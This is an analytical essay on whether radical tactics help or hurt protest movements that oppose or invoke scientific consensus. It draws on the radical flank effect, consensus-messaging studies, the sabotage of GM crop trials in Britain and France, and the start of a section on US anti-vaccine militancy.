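# Radical tactics in movements that oppose expert consensus and in movements that invoke it

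## What it means to oppose or invoke expert consensus

Many protest movements rest on a scientific claim. Campaigners against genetically modified (GM) crops have argued that the crops are dangerous to eat or grow, and campaigners against childhood vaccines have argued that the vaccines harm children. Most scientists reject both claims. By contrast, nearly all climate scientists accept the climate movement's main claim, that human activity is heating the planet, and campaigners cite that agreement as a reason to act. In both kinds of movement, some people have gone beyond marches and petitions to blockades, sabotage and, more rarely, violence.

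Activists and sociologists have long argued over whether radical tactics help or hurt a movement. Movements that cite experts may have more to lose, because a campaigner who tells the public to trust scientists risks the scientists' reputation as well as his own. Social Change Lab, which studies protest, reports a good deal of scepticism about "radical" groups among effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good), who worry that such groups might taint a field. The question now also applies to artificial intelligence, where people who warn of catastrophe also cite experts and some have begun to protest.

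### Facts and policies

An expert consensus is agreement among most relevant specialists on a stated factual claim. Researchers can establish that one exists through surveys of specialists, reviews of the published literature, or formal assessments like those of the IPCC, the United Nations body that reviews climate research. A consensus-opposing movement makes a central factual claim that most relevant experts reject. A consensus-invoking movement cites expert agreement as a main reason to believe its central factual claim.

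Whether a movement opposes or invokes expert consensus does not determine whether it is right. Majorities of experts have been wrong before, and a movement with a bad factual claim can still make a reasonable demand, such as labelling GM food so that shoppers can choose. Movements that oppose consensus usually have counter-experts, qualified specialists who support them against the majority or official view. A campaigner at a public meeting may need only one counter-expert with a doctorate.

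The most important words in the definition are "stated factual claim". It is a factual claim that burning fossil fuels is the main cause of recent warming, but licensing no new oil fields is a policy. Getting from the claim to the policy requires further premises about costs, fairness and who should pay, on which climate scientists have no special authority. Agreement is already a little lower on whether climate change is a crisis, which is partly a judgement about urgency. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) reports that between 97% and 99.9% of the peer-reviewed literature accepts human-caused climate change, while 88% of surveyed IPCC authors think climate change constitutes a crisis. Neither figure measures expert support for any particular law, let alone for blocking a motorway to get it.

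A movement can invoke a real expert consensus for its diagnosis of a problem and have none for its remedy. Campaigners easily blur the two, and so do their opponents, who sometimes treat disagreement about a carbon tax as disagreement about whether carbon emissions warm the climate.

### Scientists and the public in 2014

Pew Research Center's *Public and Scientists' Views on Science and Society* (2015) is the best-known comparison of scientists' views with the public's across several of these disputes. Pew telephoned a representative sample of 2,002 American adults in August 2014. That autumn it put the same questions online to 3,748 US-based members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a general scientific society.

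| Statement | AAAS scientists | US adults | Gap in points | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM foods are generally safe to eat | 88% | 37% | 51 | Fact |
| Climate change is mostly due to human activity | 87% | 50% | 37 | Fact |
| Childhood vaccines should be required | 86% | 68% | 18 | Policy |
| More nuclear power plants should be built | 65% | 45% | 20 | Policy |

These figures are twelve years old and serve as a historical baseline. They also come from scientists in general, a broader group than "relevant specialists". On climate, this understates agreement among specialists. Pew Research Center cites an analysis in which 97% to 98% of publishing climate researchers supported the main tenets of the IPCC, about ten points above the AAAS figure. On GM food, the survey gives no separate figure for specialists such as toxicologists.

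In the same survey, 53% of engineers favoured expanding fracking (the extraction of oil and gas by fracturing rock), compared with 42% of earth scientists and 25% of scientists with biological or medical specialties. When a policy has benefits and drawbacks in different fields, the "expert view" depends a good deal on which experts are asked.

GM crops and climate change fit the two categories well, because Pew asked scientists a factual question about each and close to nine in ten gave the same answer. On vaccines, Pew asked whether those such as the one against measles, mumps and rubella should be compulsory. Of the scientists, 86% said they should, and 13% would leave the choice to parents. A doctor could favor parental choice while thinking the vaccines safe, but hardly anyone would want to require a vaccine they thought harmful. The share of scientists who considered the vaccines safe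 was therefore probably above 86%, so a movement whose central claim is that they are dangerous counts as consensus-opposing.

The anti-nuclear movement belongs only in part with the movements that oppose expert consensus. As with vaccines, the survey question was about policy, but support was much weaker: 65% of the scientists favoured building more nuclear plants and 33% opposed it. By the same inference as for vaccines, most of the 65% presumably thought the plants acceptably safe, but the reasons of the other third are unclear. Some may have feared accidents or radioactive waste, while others may have accepted the engineers' safety case and objected to the price. A majority in every discipline was in favour, so the weaker support was not due to one hostile specialty. An opponent of nuclear power can still truthfully say that many scientists agree with her, whereas an opponent of GM food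 could say so only with some stretching, since 11% of the AAAS sample (about 410 people) called such food unsafe. The anti-nuclear movement has opposed majority expert opinion on some of its factual claims and taken one side of an open policy dispute on the rest.

Whether a movement loses credibility depends on what its audience thinks the experts believe, and audiences are often wrong about that. In the Pew survey, 67% of adults said that scientists did not have a clear understanding of the health effects of GM crops. To most Americans in 2014, a campaign against GM food therefore looked like caution while the science was unsettled, rather than opposition to science. On climate, 57% of adults said that scientists generally agreed that humans were warming the earth, and 37% said that they did not.

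*A 27-country test* cites more recent surveys from six European countries in which the public also put the scientific consensus on climate well below its true level, at between 65% (Britain) and 71% (Ireland). Its own participants came much closer, with an average estimate of 85%, but they were volunteers recruited largely through social media, and two thirds of them had a university degree.

### The radical flank effect

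"Radical tactics" can mean disruptive methods such as road blockades, illegal ones such as the destruction of a crop, or violent ones that injure or threaten people. A single act can be all three. Arguments about whether radicalism works mostly go wrong when they use evidence about one kind of tactic to draw conclusions about another, so it helps to specify the kind each time.

A radical flank is the part of a movement that uses more extreme tactics or makes more extreme demands than the movement's moderate groups. The radical flank effect is the change the flank causes in the moderates' fortunes, which is positive if they gain and negative if they lose.

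The term comes from Herbert Haines, an American sociologist who in 1984 published a study of how US civil rights organisations were funded. He used donations to test the popular view that black radicals in the 1960s had set the movement back by frightening white sympathisers. If white supporters were recoiling from the whole movement, the moderate organisations should have lost outside income as the radicals became prominent. According to Social Change Lab's summary, Haines found no "white backlash" in the accounts, and white donors gave more to the moderate black organisations.

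He later turned the argument into a book. *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, Morgan's (1990) review of the book, describes its measure, "exogenous income", as money from outside the movement, whether from individuals, churches, labour unions, foundations, corporations, the government or miscellaneous bodies such as social and fraternal groups. This measure has two advantages over surveys. Financial records show what people did at the time, not just what they were willing to say, and they exist for years when nobody asked the right survey question.

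It is also narrow. A foundation that fears riots may well give moderates more money while ordinary voters turn against the cause, and the income figures would show only the change in funding. The sociologist J. Craig Jenkins allows for this combination in an endorsement on the publisher's page for Haines's *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream, 1954-1970*. In his reading, radicals may provoke a backlash but still bring a net benefit because they put pressure on elites. The movement was also winning national attention throughout the period for many reasons, so it is hard to say how much of the new money came because of the radicals.

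It can be hard to say which groups are radical. In Social Change Lab's description of Haines's account, the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, led by Martin Luther King, is the radical organisation and the NAACP (National Association for the Advancement of Colored People), an older civil rights body, is the moderate one. Few people today would put King on a radical flank. Haines's later encyclopedia entry, *Radical Flank Effects*, defines a group as radical or moderate according to how legitimate the relevant audiences consider its aims, language and tactics. By this definition, a group can move from the radical flank to the mainstream without changing anything it does, once a more extreme group appears.

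When radical tactics help a movement's moderates, the usual explanation is a contrast effect, in which a moderate group looks more reasonable next to a more extreme one. When they hurt moderates, the explanation is that the public lumps the two groups together. Feinberg and colleagues, whom Social Change Lab cites for this view, argue that extreme actions make people identify less with a movement and that the damage can spread to its moderates. Campaigners call the underlying problem the activist's dilemma, because the tactics that win attention tend to lose popular support for the group that uses them.

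Research since Haines has not settled whether radical flanks help or harm their movements on balance. Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024), in *The Radical Flank*, review studies in which violent or disruptive flanks were associated with faster progress for a campaign. In other studies they review, Green parties lost votes near sites of environmental sabotage, or a riot lowered support for a movement. They attribute part of the disagreement to differences in what researchers measured. This seems right, because a tactic can affect votes, donations and laws differently, so a study of one is weak evidence about the others.

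For movements that dispute or cite science, five outcomes are worth keeping apart:

1. Support for the radical group itself, meaning the share of the public that approves of it or identifies with it. This is usually the easiest to measure and the least important, since many radical groups do not expect to be liked.
2. Support for the moderate groups in the same movement, in opinion, members or money. The radical flank effect proper is a change here.
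3. Support for the policy. A person can detest the people on the motorway and want the same law as before.
4. Trust in the experts. A movement pays a credibility cost when its conduct lowers trust in its factual claims or in the experts it cites. Few studies of protest have any reason to measure this, but the claim about consensus-invoking movements stands or falls with it.
5. What was decided: the law that passed, the trial that a company abandoned, the plant that nobody built. Decisions have many causes, so even a clear win is poor evidence about the tactic that came before it.

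Sabotage can do badly on the first four and still succeed on the fifth, if it makes a project too expensive to continue.

### Why radicalism might cost these movements more, or less

The argument that radical tactics do more harm to movements that invoke expert consensus rests on how people come to believe scientific claims. Almost nobody checks the temperature record. People accept that humans are warming the planet because they trust those who say so, and a movement that says "listen to the scientists" relies on trust that the scientists earned. If its activists then block an ambulance, some listeners will think less of the message, and perhaps of the scientists too. A movement that has already broken with the official experts doesn't rely on public trust in them, so it doesn't have that trust to lose.

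Experts can also publicly criticise a movement that invokes them. Climate scientists are numerous, many work for public institutions, and a good many want to be seen as neutral. When they disown a protest, people take the rebuke seriously because the protesters have told everyone to listen to climate scientists. Counter-experts have less reason to disown anyone. They have lost some of their professional standing because of their position, and the movement may be the main place where people still respect them.

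A campaign that presents itself as the voice of evidence attracts people who value evidence and calm argument, and they may be the first to leave when it turns disruptive. In one of two experiments by Dasch and colleagues, people who already sympathised with the cause reacted more strongly than others to the choice of tactics. This offers some support for the idea, but the experiment was about an anti-fracking campaign and did not vary whether experts backed the campaign.

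It is just as easy to argue that movements that invoke expert consensus lose less by using radical tactics. The temperature record is the same whether or not protesters glue themselves to roads. The public also learns about a consensus from textbooks, weather services, national academies and family doctors, and protesters are probably not the most trusted source. Someone disgusted by a blockade can stop listening to the blockaders and still believe the weather service. When a movement opposes the consensus, few people outside it advance its factual claim, so the public has little reason left to believe the claim if it comes to see the campaigners as thugs.

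The contrast effect should also work better for a movement that has expert support. A moderate climate group asks for roughly what official advisers recommend, so it is a respectable choice for people who share the radicals' worry but dislike their tactics. A moderate anti-vaccine group cannot offer quite the same respectability, because most doctors reject even its mildest factual claim, and the existence of a more violent group does not change the doctors' minds.

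Both arguments are plausible, and they are mostly about different quantities. Suppose a moderate group has 40 supporters in every 100 people and gains 3 more because it looks better by comparison with a new radical flank. Suppose also that some of the original 40 support the group only because experts back its claims, and that the radicals' conduct shakes the confidence of these people in particular.

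If 20 of the 40 rely on expert backing, the gain disappears once 3 of those 20 leave, which is 15% of them. If only 5 rely on it, 3 of the 5 must leave before the gain is gone, or 60%. The rule is a simple division:

break-even share = supporters gained by contrast ÷ supporters who rely on expert backing

If a larger share leaves, the moderates end up worse off than they began. If a quarter of the reliant supporters leave, the first group gains 3 in 100 and loses 5, a net loss of 2, while the second still has a net gain of nearly 2.

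The first argument is that consensus-invoking movements have many supporters who rely on trust in experts, and that a high share of them leave. The second is that almost none of them leave, because people do not blame the weather service for the blockade, and that the contrast gain is also larger. If that gain were 6 instead of 3, the group with 20 reliant supporters could lose up to 30% of them and still break even. The example leaves out people who never cared about experts and leave because they dislike disruption, since both kinds of movement have them and the comparison needs only the extra loss caused by falling trust in experts. It also counts only support for the moderates, so it omits any fall in trust among people who were never supporters.

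### How far expert agreement moves people

No study counts the supporters who "rely on expert backing". The closest evidence comes from many experiments on consensus messaging, in which researchers tell some people how many scientists agree on a claim, tell others something unrelated, and compare the two groups' beliefs afterward. The more that news of expert agreement changes people's beliefs, the more valuable it is to movements that invoke it, and the more those movements may have to lose.

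The broadest summary is a preregistered meta-analysis, meaning that the researchers fixed its methods in advance. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg et al., 2022) combined 43 experiments that tested messages about the scientific consensus on climate change, GM food and vaccination. A single message raised people's estimate of the consensus by 0.55 standard deviations, but their own belief in the scientific fact by only 0.12. On a bell-shaped distribution, the first effect would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 71st percentile, and the second to about the 55th.

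The effects were very similar for climate change and GM food, so a consensus seems to influence people about as much when it counts against a movement as when it supports one. Kerr and Wilson (2018), in *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*, had found the same pattern in a single experiment. They gave psychology students messages on both topics. On both, the messages changed the students' view of what scientists thought, which in turn moved their own beliefs towards the scientists' position. But Van Stekelenburg was also lead author of a study in which researchers first explained to people what a scientific consensus is and then told them what it was. According to Newswise's *Understanding Scientific Consensus May Correct Misperceptions About GMOs but Not Climate Change*, this worked for GM food and was less effective for climate. The meta-analysis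 deserves more weight because it covers 43 experiments rather than one.

The meta-analysis had too few experiments on vaccination to conclude anything, but there is evidence from outside the laboratory. *Interventions Based on Social Norms Could Benefit From Considering Adversarial Information Environments* cites a large field study in the Czech Republic in which more people took a COVID-19 vaccine after researchers told them of a consensus of trust in it. The study showed a change in behavior, which most of these experiments did not.

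Telling people about the scientific consensus on climate change can shift their beliefs, but the evidence that it builds support for climate policy is thin. *A 27-country test* randomly assigned 10,527 people to one of three groups. A control group read nothing about the consensus, a second group learned that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening, and a third learned this and also that 88% agree it is a crisis. The 97% message raised estimates of the consensus by 0.47 of a standard deviation, belief in human causation by 0.10, belief that the climate is changing by 0.06 and worry by 0.05. Support for public action rose by 0.02, with a confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.08. The data were about one and a half times as likely if the message had no effect on support as if it had one, which the paper rightly calls weak evidence against an effect.

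Adding the crisis figure did not further increase belief, worry or policy support. One reason may be that people already had a fairly accurate idea of the figure. The researchers also suggest that 88% may be too low to persuade, since even slight dissent among scientists can undermine a consensus message once the public notices it. If they are right, a few counter-experts can do considerable harm to a movement that invokes consensus, as can a few of its own experts who publicly disown it.

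The message also does not seem to provoke the people one would expect to resent it. Participants on the political right, and those with little trust in climate scientists, corrected their estimates of the consensus more than others did, mainly because their initial estimates were less accurate. Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022), in *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives*, pooled 20 experiments with 19,200 participants to test whether such messages backfire. They acknowledge that some conservatives may resent being told what scientists think, but found no evidence across the studies that the messages drive conservatives away from the scientific view.

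These results favour the second argument, though not conclusively. If telling people about a consensus barely moves their support for policy, then damaging their belief in that consensus should barely move it either, and the number of reliant supporters in the invented example would be nearer 5 than 20. However, all the experiments in the meta-analysis tested a single exposure, while a climate supporter may have heard about the 97% for twenty years, and the experiments cannot measure the effect of that repetition. Several American studies have also found that consensus messages raise support for action, directly or through a chain of intermediate beliefs, and the design of the 27-country study could not trace such a chain. Most important, consensus-messaging experiments test what happens when people learn that scientists agree, not when they stop trusting scientists. Hearing about the consensus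 again would add almost nothing to the support of someone who already believes in it, but that support could fall a lot if they decided that the people behind the consensus were activists. To detect such a fall, researchers have to measure trust in scientists before and after people see a protest, or show different protests to different people and ask whom they believe.

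## Destroyed GM crop trials in Britain and France

The movement against GM crops opposed the scientific consensus on food safety. Its main radical tactic was to enter fields and destroy the plants, which was illegal. Researchers have few measurements of trust from the campaign, but they have counts of destroyed trials, opinion surveys from countries with and without sabotage, and a list of companies that gave up on GM crops.

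### Night raids in Britain, signed actions in France

Researchers and seed companies test GM crops in field trials to see how they perform outdoors and affect nearby plants and insects. A trial plot stands in the open for months, and a few people can ruin it in one night.

Doherty and Hayes (2012), in *Tactics, Traditions, and Opportunities*, traced the destruction in both countries through newsletters, press reports and interviews. Small groups of British environmentalists began secretly damaging trials in 1996 and 1997, and hardly anyone outside activist circles heard about it. The press took more interest in spring 1998, when activists wrecked a field of GM sugar beet in Norfolk at night and a two-week protest camp opened on the site four days later. Activists had damaged 40 small trial sites by the end of that year and another 70 in 1999. The government then began a larger programme of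 farm-scale trials. By its end in 2003, activists claimed to have destroyed or damaged 91 of the 476 trials, or 19%.

Most British raiders left before anyone saw them. But in July 1998, six people in a campaign called genetiX snowball publicly attacked a Monsanto trial and invited others to do the same and face arrest. Over 1,000 people pledged support, but very few took part, and injunctions obtained by Monsanto and others hampered those who did. Courts in England and Wales convicted crop destroyers in only two cases and imposed small fines.

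In the best-known British action, which was also public, Greenpeace activists destroyed GM maize at Lyng in Norfolk in 1999. Twenty-eight of them stood trial, including Peter Melchett, the executive director of Greenpeace UK. They argued that they had a lawful excuse because they believed they were protecting neighbouring crops from GM pollen. The first jury could not agree on the charge of criminal damage, and a second acquitted them in September 2000. Jurors did not have to decide whether the pollen was harmful, so the verdict was not a finding against GM crops, but it was excellent publicity. The action also caused trouble among allies, because Greenpeace had not consulted GenetiX snowball, which had planned to target the same site. Some of Greenpeace's own national offices thought the action compromised their commitment to non-violence.

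In France, José Bové and René Riesel of the Confédération paysanne, a left-wing union of small farmers, organised most of the early raids, which began in June 1997. A national campaign, the Faucheurs volontaires ("volunteer reapers"), followed in 2003. About 7,000 people registered, and members had to sign a charter of non-violent civil disobedience. The campaign often announced its actions in advance and allowed members to destroy plants only with their hands and feet.

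One participant told Doherty and Hayes how 58 activists destroyed a Monsanto maize trial at Poinville in August 2007. About ten gendarmes were waiting but said they lacked the means to stop the activists, who handed over a list of names and showed their identity cards. When the activists asked to carry the maize to a nearby Monsanto factory, the gendarmes asked only that they first snap the stalks and remove the pollen. A court discharged all 58, but an appeal court later convicted them.

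The French campaign destroyed a larger share of the trials than the British one. In September 2003, 1,400 scientists and researchers signed a petition in which they expressed frustration at how well the tactic was working and estimated that activists had destroyed half of that summer's field trials. Activists also destroyed about half of each year's trials over the next four years.

### Why the two campaigns differed

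Doherty and Hayes first try the standard explanation in their field, that political institutions shape protest. Britain and France were both centralised states that tended to shut environmental campaigners out. In both, the public disliked GM food, the largest farmers' union supported it, and a centre-left government favoured it overall but had an environment minister sympathetic to the campaigners. These similarities may explain why activists in both countries turned to sabotage, which was much rarer in more decentralised Germany and Spain, but they cannot explain why one campaign acted secretly and the other openly.

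Doherty and Hayes look for an explanation in the traditions activists inherited. The Faucheurs presented themselves as responsible citizens of the Republic. They cited the right to insurrection in the 1793 constitution, called their disobedience "civic" rather than "civil", and wanted the state to regulate more. They accepted public research on GM organisms as long as it stayed in the laboratory.

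The British raiders came mostly from local anarchist groups that had fought road-building earlier in the decade. They distrusted the courts and did not want to use court cases as a platform. They used jokes to avoid frightening people. One group in Fife left large X shapes in the ruined crop and issued a press release purportedly from aliens. Another called itself Ambridge Against Genetics, after the village in a BBC radio soap opera.

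The penalties support this account. French courts imposed substantial fines and suspended sentences, and Bové spent 42 days in prison in 2003 for destroying GM rice. If activists had been trying to avoid punishment, the French should have acted covertly and the British openly. But tradition was not the only cause. Riesel, Bové's early partner, favoured covert action against the state, and the French campaign became open only after the two men split. The French also had a farmers' union to lead them, while Britain's only major farmers' organisation supported GM crops.

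The open French campaign brought radicals and moderates together in a coalition that included Greenpeace France and several organic farming groups. The environment minister met its leaders in July 2007, and the Confédération paysanne worked on amendments to the GM bill of 2008. When about a hundred activists destroyed a trial at Valdivienne that year, the government for the first time did not condemn the destruction. By Haines's definition, the Faucheurs were moving towards the mainstream while they continued to destroy maize. In Britain the large environmental groups had occasional contact with the night raiders but did not plan with them. Doherty and Hayes report no sign that moderates in either country lost access to government because of the sabotage, but they did not measure the moderates' membership, income or public support.

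### Did sabotage turn the public against GM food?

Opposition to GM food rose in every European Union country between 1996 and 1999. The figures below come from the Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey. The 1999 figures are from Gaskell's *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union* (2000), and the 1996 figures are from a secondary account, Mohorčich's *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us* (2018). Mohorčich's table gives the same 1999 figure for Britain as Gaskell, 53%, but the text gives 51%.

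| Country | Opposed, 1996 | Opposed, 1999 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 51% | 81% | +30 |
| Luxembourg | 44% | 70% | +26 |
| Belgium | 28% | 53% | +25 |
| **Britain** | 33% | 53% | +20 |
| **France** | 46% | 65% | +19 |
| Portugal | 28% | 45% | +17 |
| Ireland | 27% | 44% | +17 |
| Italy | 39% | 51% | +12 |
| Spain | 20% | 30% | +10 |
| Denmark | 57% | 65% | +8 |
| Finland | 23% | 31% | +8 |
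| Germany | 44% | 51% | +7 |
| Netherlands | 22% | 25% | +3 |
| Austria | 69% | 70% | +1 |
| Sweden | 58% | 59% | +1 |

These percentages make the growth in opposition look larger than it was. Gaskell counted as opponents those who thought GM food useless, risky and morally unacceptable and did not want it encouraged. He then excluded everyone whose answers fitted neither this pattern nor one of two supportive ones. Among those who remained, opposition across the EU rose from 39% to 53%. Among all respondents, it rose only from 20% to 24%, while support fell from 32% to 21%. Most of the rise to 53% came from this fall in support. If support had held steady, the growth in opponents would have raised the figure only to about 43%.

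A comparison between countries gives little reason to think that sabotage moved public opinion much. Activists did most of it in Britain and France, where opposition rose by 20 and 19 points, compared with an average of about 13 in the other thirteen countries. That gap of seven points is small next to the variation among the thirteen, where the change ranged from 1 to 30 points. Three countries with far less sabotage had larger rises than either Britain or France, and Gaskell suggests that the rise in Greece may be the result of an intensive national campaign that led to supermarket boycotts. The comparison is crude, since Austria and Sweden were already hostile in 1996 and news of British raids could have reached other countries.

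The timing is also evidence against a large effect. *Biotechnology and the European public*, by Allum, Bauer and colleagues, dates the later survey to November 1999. The British raids had been in the news for about eighteen months by then, and the French campaign that destroyed half of all trials came four years later.

Mad cow disease is the most familiar rival explanation. In March 1996 the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef, after years of official assurances that beef was safe. Gaskell thinks this and other food scares made Europeans more anxious about what they ate. But in the first of the two surveys, taken that autumn, only 33% of the decided public in Britain opposed GM food. The scare may have made people quicker to distrust later official assurances about food, but on its own it does not explain why opposition grew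 after 1996.

Shoppers also had nothing to gain from the first GM foods. Europeans in the same survey strongly supported genetic testing and GM medicines, and would accept risk where they saw a benefit. This explains why GM food was vulnerable, but the products had been just as useless to shoppers in 1996 as they were in 1999, so something else must have set off the change.

Sabotage seems most likely to have affected opinion through news coverage. According to Mohorčich, Gaskell found that a surge in European press coverage between 1993 and 1996 came before the rise in hostility, and that hostility tracked the amount of coverage, not how negative it was. If so, crop destruction could have reduced support for GM food by keeping it in the papers, even where readers disliked the raiders. The most likely example is the Lyng raid, which came only months before the 1999 survey. But the surge that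 Gaskell measured was over before the press noticed any raids, and the cloning of Dolly the sheep put genetic engineering on front pages in February 1997 without activists' help.

### The supermarkets and the moratorium

Iceland, a British supermarket chain whose chief executive belonged to Greenpeace, announced in March 1998 that it would remove GM ingredients from its own-brand products, about two months before the Norfolk raid made the news. According to Mohorčich, nearly every large supermarket and food manufacturer in Europe then did the same. Gaskell says that the British chains acted more to protect their competitive position than out of concern for safety, but people in his focus groups took the withdrawals as proof that the food had been unsafe all along. Lawful pressure on one retailer therefore started the withdrawals, which then increased public alarm, and sabotage played little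 part in this.

In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new GM approvals until the EU tightened its rules. This turned an existing halt into a de facto moratorium that lasted until 2004. EU decisions on new crops required a qualified majority of 62 of the 87 votes then held by member states, so 26 votes could prevent one, and the five countries had 30. Public opposition was above 50% in all five, but only France had seen much crop destruction, and only France and Italy had Green parties in government. The best explanation for the moratorium is therefore that the five countries had hostile publics and enough combined votes to block approvals.

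France's ten votes mattered because without them the group would have had only 20 and would have needed another ally. French activists can claim some credit if their early raids helped to change the government's mind. Doherty and Hayes say that successive French governments were responding to growing public opposition. The raids may still have contributed, but Doherty and Hayes set out to explain why activists chose their tactics and do not isolate the effect of those tactics. When they write that direct action succeeded "by any yardstick", they are describing what happened in the two countries, and most of it had other causes too.

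### Raising the cost of research

Sabotage can also succeed without persuading anyone, by making trials too expensive or unreliable to run. If activists destroy half of all trials each season and a crop needs three seasons of data, a trial has a one in eight chance of finishing (½ × ½ × ½), assuming each season's risk is independent. A company would then have to start eight trials, on average, for each one it completed. At the British rate, if about a fifth of trials fail each season, just over half would survive all three.

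Limagrain, a large French seed group, said in 2007 that it would end its GM research in France if the destruction continued, and it later moved its trials out of Europe. This move is the clearest result of the whole campaign, because Limagrain named the destruction as its reason. Activists destroyed Monsanto's five remaining trials in 2008 and a trial of GM vines at a public research institute in Colmar in August 2010. France had no new field trials between 2007 and the time Doherty and Hayes were writing.

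The British evidence is weaker. In March 2004, Bayer had government backing to grow a GM maize commercially but decided not to seek the licence. More than 50 protests had targeted the company in the preceding months, but Bayer said the government's conditions would make the variety uneconomic. Both may have influenced the decision, since property damage as well as regulations can matter to a company with thin margins. Attempts to restart trials at British research centres in 2007 and 2008 failed after renewed sabotage and direct action.

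Campaigners often said that nobody knew enough about how GM crops would affect the countryside, but destroying trials also removes data that could refute or support their objections. More thorough sabotage would have destroyed the movement's best scientific evidence, which came from the British farm-scale trials. Most of these trials survived, and their results, published from 2003, showed that fields of GM beet and oilseed rape had fewer weeds and fewer of some insects than conventional fields, because of the weedkillers farmers used on them. The government then refused to back those two crops.

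### Rothamsted, 2012

In spring 2012 Rothamsted Research, a publicly funded institute in Hertfordshire, was growing wheat engineered to give off an alarm scent that aphids use to warn one another. Its scientists hoped the scent would drive aphids away and attract the wasps that prey on them, so that farmers could spray less. A group called Take the Flour Back announced that it would "decontaminate" the site on 27 May.

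The scientists responded with an open letter and a video asking the protesters not to destroy years of work. They compared the plan to removing books from a library to stop others from reading them, and offered to meet the protesters. Thousands of people signed a petition supporting the scientists, and much of the press took their side. An intruder did minor damage a week before the protest. A few hundred people came to the protest itself, and police kept them away from the wheat.

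The appeal influenced onlookers more than the protesters, who turned up anyway. It probably helped that the institute was public, the scientists spoke for themselves, and the crop was meant to reduce chemical use, which made it hard to present the trial as a corporate scheme. Take the Flour Back did not stop the trial, and Rothamsted went on to run others. In January 2013 Mark Lynas, an environmental writer who had pulled up GM crops in the 1990s, publicly apologised for doing so. None of this shows that the wider public changed its mind about GM food.

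The trial ran to the end. The GM wheat's scent had repelled aphids in the laboratory, but in the field the wheat had as many aphids as ordinary wheat. The team published this result in 2015. If the campaigners had destroyed the trial as they planned, they would have prevented a finding they would have liked.

The raid failed, but the threat of attack roughly quadrupled the cost of the institute's trial. The research cost roughly £730,000, and fencing and security added about £2.2 million. A public funder could afford that for one prominent experiment, but hardly for dozens of routine ones.

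### Golden Rice

Golden Rice is genetically modified to produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Public and non-profit institutes developed it for poor countries where a lack of the vitamin blinds and kills children. On 8 August 2013 several hundred people broke into a trial plot in the Bicol region of the Philippines and uprooted the plants. First reports described them as farmers, but local officials told Lynas, who visited soon afterwards, that activists had led the attack.

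Scientists reacted to this destruction much more angrily than they had to the loss of commercial maize. Eleven prominent researchers condemned it in an editorial in *Science* that September, and thousands signed a petition. In 2016 more than a hundred Nobel laureates called on Greenpeace to stop opposing GM crops, especially Golden Rice. Greenpeace denied that it was blocking the rice. Few scientists had shared the movement's safety concerns to begin with, but attacks on a humanitarian project made many of them willing to campaign against the movement by name.

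The raid seems to have delayed the rice very little. The trial plot was one of several, and in 2014 the developers reported that the version being tested yielded less than varieties farmers already grew. They switched to another version, which Philippine regulators approved for food in 2019 and for planting in 2021.

A lawsuit later stopped Golden Rice, which the raid had failed to do. Opponents including Greenpeace and MASIPAG, a network of farmers and scientists, sought a writ that protects the constitutional right to a healthy environment. The Supreme Court issued the writ in 2023 and passed the case to the Court of Appeals, which in April 2024 revoked the permits for Golden Rice and for an insect-resistant eggplant. The judges cited conflicting scientific views and a lack of full certainty about safety. The opponents could win without a majority of scientists because enough qualified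 dissent allowed the court to apply the precautionary principle, which lets regulators act against a possible harm before anyone has proved it.

### Europe loosens its rules

The EU's restrictions outlasted the raids by many years. On 17 June 2026, the European Parliament gave final approval to looser rules for plants made with newer methods such as CRISPR gene editing. Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026) calls the law the most radical change to EU rules on GM organisms in three decades. The law entered into force on 16 July and will apply from 17 July 2028, according to the European Commission. England had already loosened its rules for gene-edited plants under a 2023 Act.

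The EU law divides plants made with new genomic techniques into two categories (European Parliament, *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed*, 2026). Plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced are exempt from most GM rules. Critics object to this exemption, and Meunier notes in *The deregulation of the GMO/NGT adopted in Strasbourg* (2026) that these plants will need no risk assessment and that only their seed will carry a label. Plants with more extensive changes remain under the old rules, which require risk assessment and full labelling, and governments may still ban farmers from growing them.

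A plant engineered to tolerate weedkiller or to produce a known insecticide cannot enter the first category. British activists raided many trials of weedkiller-tolerant crops, and the French campaign fought an insect-resistant maize. The old restrictions therefore still cover the kinds of crop that activists mainly destroyed. Lawmakers relaxed the rules for newer plants, whose developers promise traits such as drought resistance.

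Recent surveys do not show that the public has adopted the scientists' view. In a Pew survey of 20 countries in 2019 and 2020, a median of 48% called GM food unsafe to eat and only 13% called it safe, while many said they did not know enough to judge. GLOBAL 2000's *Gentechnik* (2026), a statement from an Austrian environmental group, cites a poll in which 85% of Austrians wanted clear labels on GM food. The poll came from an association that promotes food without genetic engineering, and people can want labels without opposing the food. The European Parliament passed the law anyway, so public distrust no longer guarantees that the EU will reject such a law.

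Opponents have now gone to court. *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*, by the British campaign group GMWatch, reports that the EU's judicial portal published two cases in September 2026, one by the Slovak government and the other by a German organic plant-breeding association and others. BIO AUSTRIA (2026), an association of organic farmers that wants Austria to join Slovakia's case, says the Slovak government cited considerable protests and effects that it considers insufficiently understood. Slovakia can raise this uncertainty in court without anyone destroying the field trials that could help reduce it.

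## Anti-vaccine militancy in the United States

Scientists support childhood vaccines at least as firmly as they support GM food, but the American anti-vaccine movement has never had a campaign like the raids on GM crops. Its best-known radical acts since 2015 are a shove, a thrown cup of blood, a blocked gate and a fatal shooting, along with years of threats. In the same period, the movement lost two fights over school vaccination in California, and then one of its leaders became head of the federal health department. The radical acts probably had little to do with the California defeats or the appointment.

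### The California exemption laws

Until 2016, parents in California could refuse school vaccines because of their personal beliefs. After a measles outbreak at Disneyland in the winter of 2014–15, the legislature passed SB 277, which left only medical exemptions. Richard Pan, a state senator and paediatrician, co-authored the bill. Opponents packed the hearings, but the governor signed it in June 2015. The share of kindergartners with all their required vaccines rose from about 90% in 2014–15 to about 96% two years later.

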